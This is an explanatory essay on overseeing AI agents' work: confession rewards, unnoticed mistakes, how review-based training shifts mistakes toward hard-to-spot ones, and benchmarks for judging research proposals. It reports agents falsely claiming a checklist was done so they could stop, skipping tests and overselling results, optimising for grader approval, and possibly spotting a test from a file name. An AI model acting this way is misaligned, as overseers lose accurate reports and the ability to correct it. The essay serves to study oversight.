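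Scoring an agent's confession separately from its answer can remove the incentive to hide mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent skips the tests and its answer earns 10 points because it looks finished. If admitting the omission would lower the score by 4 points, the agent gets 10 for staying silent and 6 for being honest, so training favours silence. If the answer instead keeps its 10 points whatever the confession contains, and an honest confession earns another 5, the agent gets 15 for admitting the omission and 10 for concealing it.

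This still requires a judge that can usually tell an honest confession from a false one. In the example, the judge could search the transcript for a test command, but checking a confession about a long proof would be much harder. The separate reward also makes it easier for the overseer to learn about a failure, but it gives the agent no new reason to run the tests, and the overseer still has to act on the failure.

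Greenblatt's experience loosely supports separating the rewards. Greenblatt set up a system that let an agent stop only after it had printed a statement that it had completed a checklist. Sometimes the agent printed the statement when it was false. When Greenblatt asked afterwards whether the agent had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't. The false statement was useful to the agent because it allowed the agent to stop. But this incentive may not be the whole explanation, because Greenblatt also found that agents responded much better to a human user than to automatic checks.

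### Mistakes the agent hasn't noticed

Suppose an agent writes the faulty averaging function with the slice `r[-k:-1]`, believing that the slice includes the newest reading. The agent can then honestly but falsely report that the function averages the last k readings, because it doesn't know about the mistake.

| What happened | Example | Could an honest report include it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent skipped a step | It never ran the tests | Yes |
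| The agent saw an error | The setup script printed a failure | Yes, if the agent understood the message |
| The agent guessed | It estimated a ticket price it couldn't find | Yes, as an assumption |
| The agent misunderstood something | It thinks the slice includes the newest reading | No |

Honesty training could help with the first three rows, but for the last, someone has to find the mistake by running the function, rereading the code or asking a separate critic. A confession that lists no failures is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct, even if the agent is perfectly honest.

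It is often hard to tell which row a case belongs in. When a model showed Greenblatt a sample of its flawed questions, it may have known about the flaw and not mentioned it, or it may have noticed the flaw only when Greenblatt asked about issues and it looked again. To fix the problem, a developer would need better incentives in the first case and more checking in the second.

The Docent team counted a statement as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate one. The 34.7% therefore excludes mistakes that the agent could not have known about, which would remain even if developers eliminated overselling.

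Agents could also help by saying where they are unsure, since an overseer could start checking there. But Greenblatt almost never saw a model say unprompted that it might have done a poor job.

### Which mistakes survive training

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training leaves behind the mistakes reviewers don't notice. Their argument is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Some of this research involves judgements with no clear standard of success, such as how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to the next. If people's judgement on such questions is systematically wrong, training a model on their approval will teach it to make the mistakes they approve of.

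In a hypothetical example, a model's work contains 100 mistakes, of which 80 are easy to notice and 20 are hard to notice. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and training then removes mistakes of each kind in the same proportions.

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice | Caught in review | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 74 | 26 |
| After training | 8 | 18 | 9 | 17 |

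Reviewers used to catch 74% of the mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are harder to find and they now catch about 35%. They might not realise this, because they see only that the number of mistakes they find has fallen from 74 to 9. The number they miss has also fallen, from 26 to 17, so each piece of work contains fewer undetected mistakes.

So filtering out the obvious mistakes leaves an overseer worse off only if something else also happens. The model might produce three times as much work, and then reviewers would miss 51 mistakes even if they reviewed all of it. Or training might create new mistakes that are hard to notice, as it apparently did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where people accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training.

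Evidence from current agents supports the argument only in part. Greenblatt found that agents were most likely to skip the hard parts of a task, where it isn't immediately obvious whether they have finished. Greenblatt's impression is also that models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. These are impressions from experienced users, not measurements.

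However, many of the failures in these accounts, such as a failed script or a test that nobody ran, are easy to confirm. These failures may have survived training because the graders didn't look at the transcript, and they may survive in use because the user doesn't look either. That would fit the argument, but it would also mean that a slightly more careful overseer could catch them. Neither Greenblatt nor the Docent team could count the mistakes that nobody has noticed, so their evidence can't show how many there are.

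Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why a mistake might escape review. One is that an agent may do something no person would think to check for. For example, it might save a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, in a file called `scheming_test.py`. A model that saw the name could work out that it was being tested and behave well. Someone who noticed this mistake could explain it in one sentence and fix it in a few seconds.

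A mistake can also lie in how somebody combines several studies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly suggesting that a model is safe. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all are wrong when it is false, the chance is at least 10%. A critic who reviews the studies one at a time may have no objection to any of them, because the mistake is in treating them as independent. Only a critic who knows about the shared assumption can put the mistake into words.

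In many fields, later work or practical experience would eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in alignment research this could happen only after a company had deployed a dangerous model.

### Letting experiments decide

The best reply to this argument is that training doesn't have to reward human approval. If the reward depends on experimental results, a persuasive explanation doesn't increase it. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures in AI models, including deception, and their methods were scored on safety benchmarks. The best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

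The agents could have found methods that improved the benchmark scores without making the models safer. Anthropic therefore also tested the best methods on a model 4.5 times larger and with Petri, a separate audit of a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. The improvements held up in both tests. An overseer can rely on such results without believing the agent's explanation of why its method works.

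Someone still has to decide whether the tests measure the right thing. Anthropic acknowledges that audits like Petri are only proxies for how models behave in the real world, and it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Mistakes can also survive benchmarks, since optimising against a benchmark can leave the failures it doesn't measure. Adding a second, different test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

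Models can also be very good at learning from experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best attempts by human experts. The experts needed about 2.3 times as much computation for their experiments to reach the same score, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37 times. In these tasks, bad ideas soon produce bad results that both the model and its overseer can see.

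### Judging research proposals

A research proposal has no results yet, so an overseer has to judge it by reading. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

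Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the preferences of one pair of researchers with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose because somebody misread a proposal, which a colleague can correct in a sentence. Others were about whether a technique would work, which an explanation may not settle.

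The final test has 92 fairly clear pairs of proposals, with scores at least two points apart. The researchers' estimated agreement on these pairs is 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even the 60% result might be due to chance.

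Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. If those 74 are among the same 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right, fewer than the nine expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it, though a proposal can answer a question directly and still be a poor use of a researcher's time.

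The models' low scores may partly reflect how little effort the test requires. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before choosing and couldn't search the web.

Nobody has carried out the proposed studies to see which were worthwhile, so a model that agrees with researchers may still be wrong. If researchers share a blind spot, a model with the same blind spot would score higher than one without it. The test also records only which proposal a model prefers. A model could pick the better proposal for a bad reason, or pick the worse one and still point out a real flaw in the other that a researcher had overlooked.
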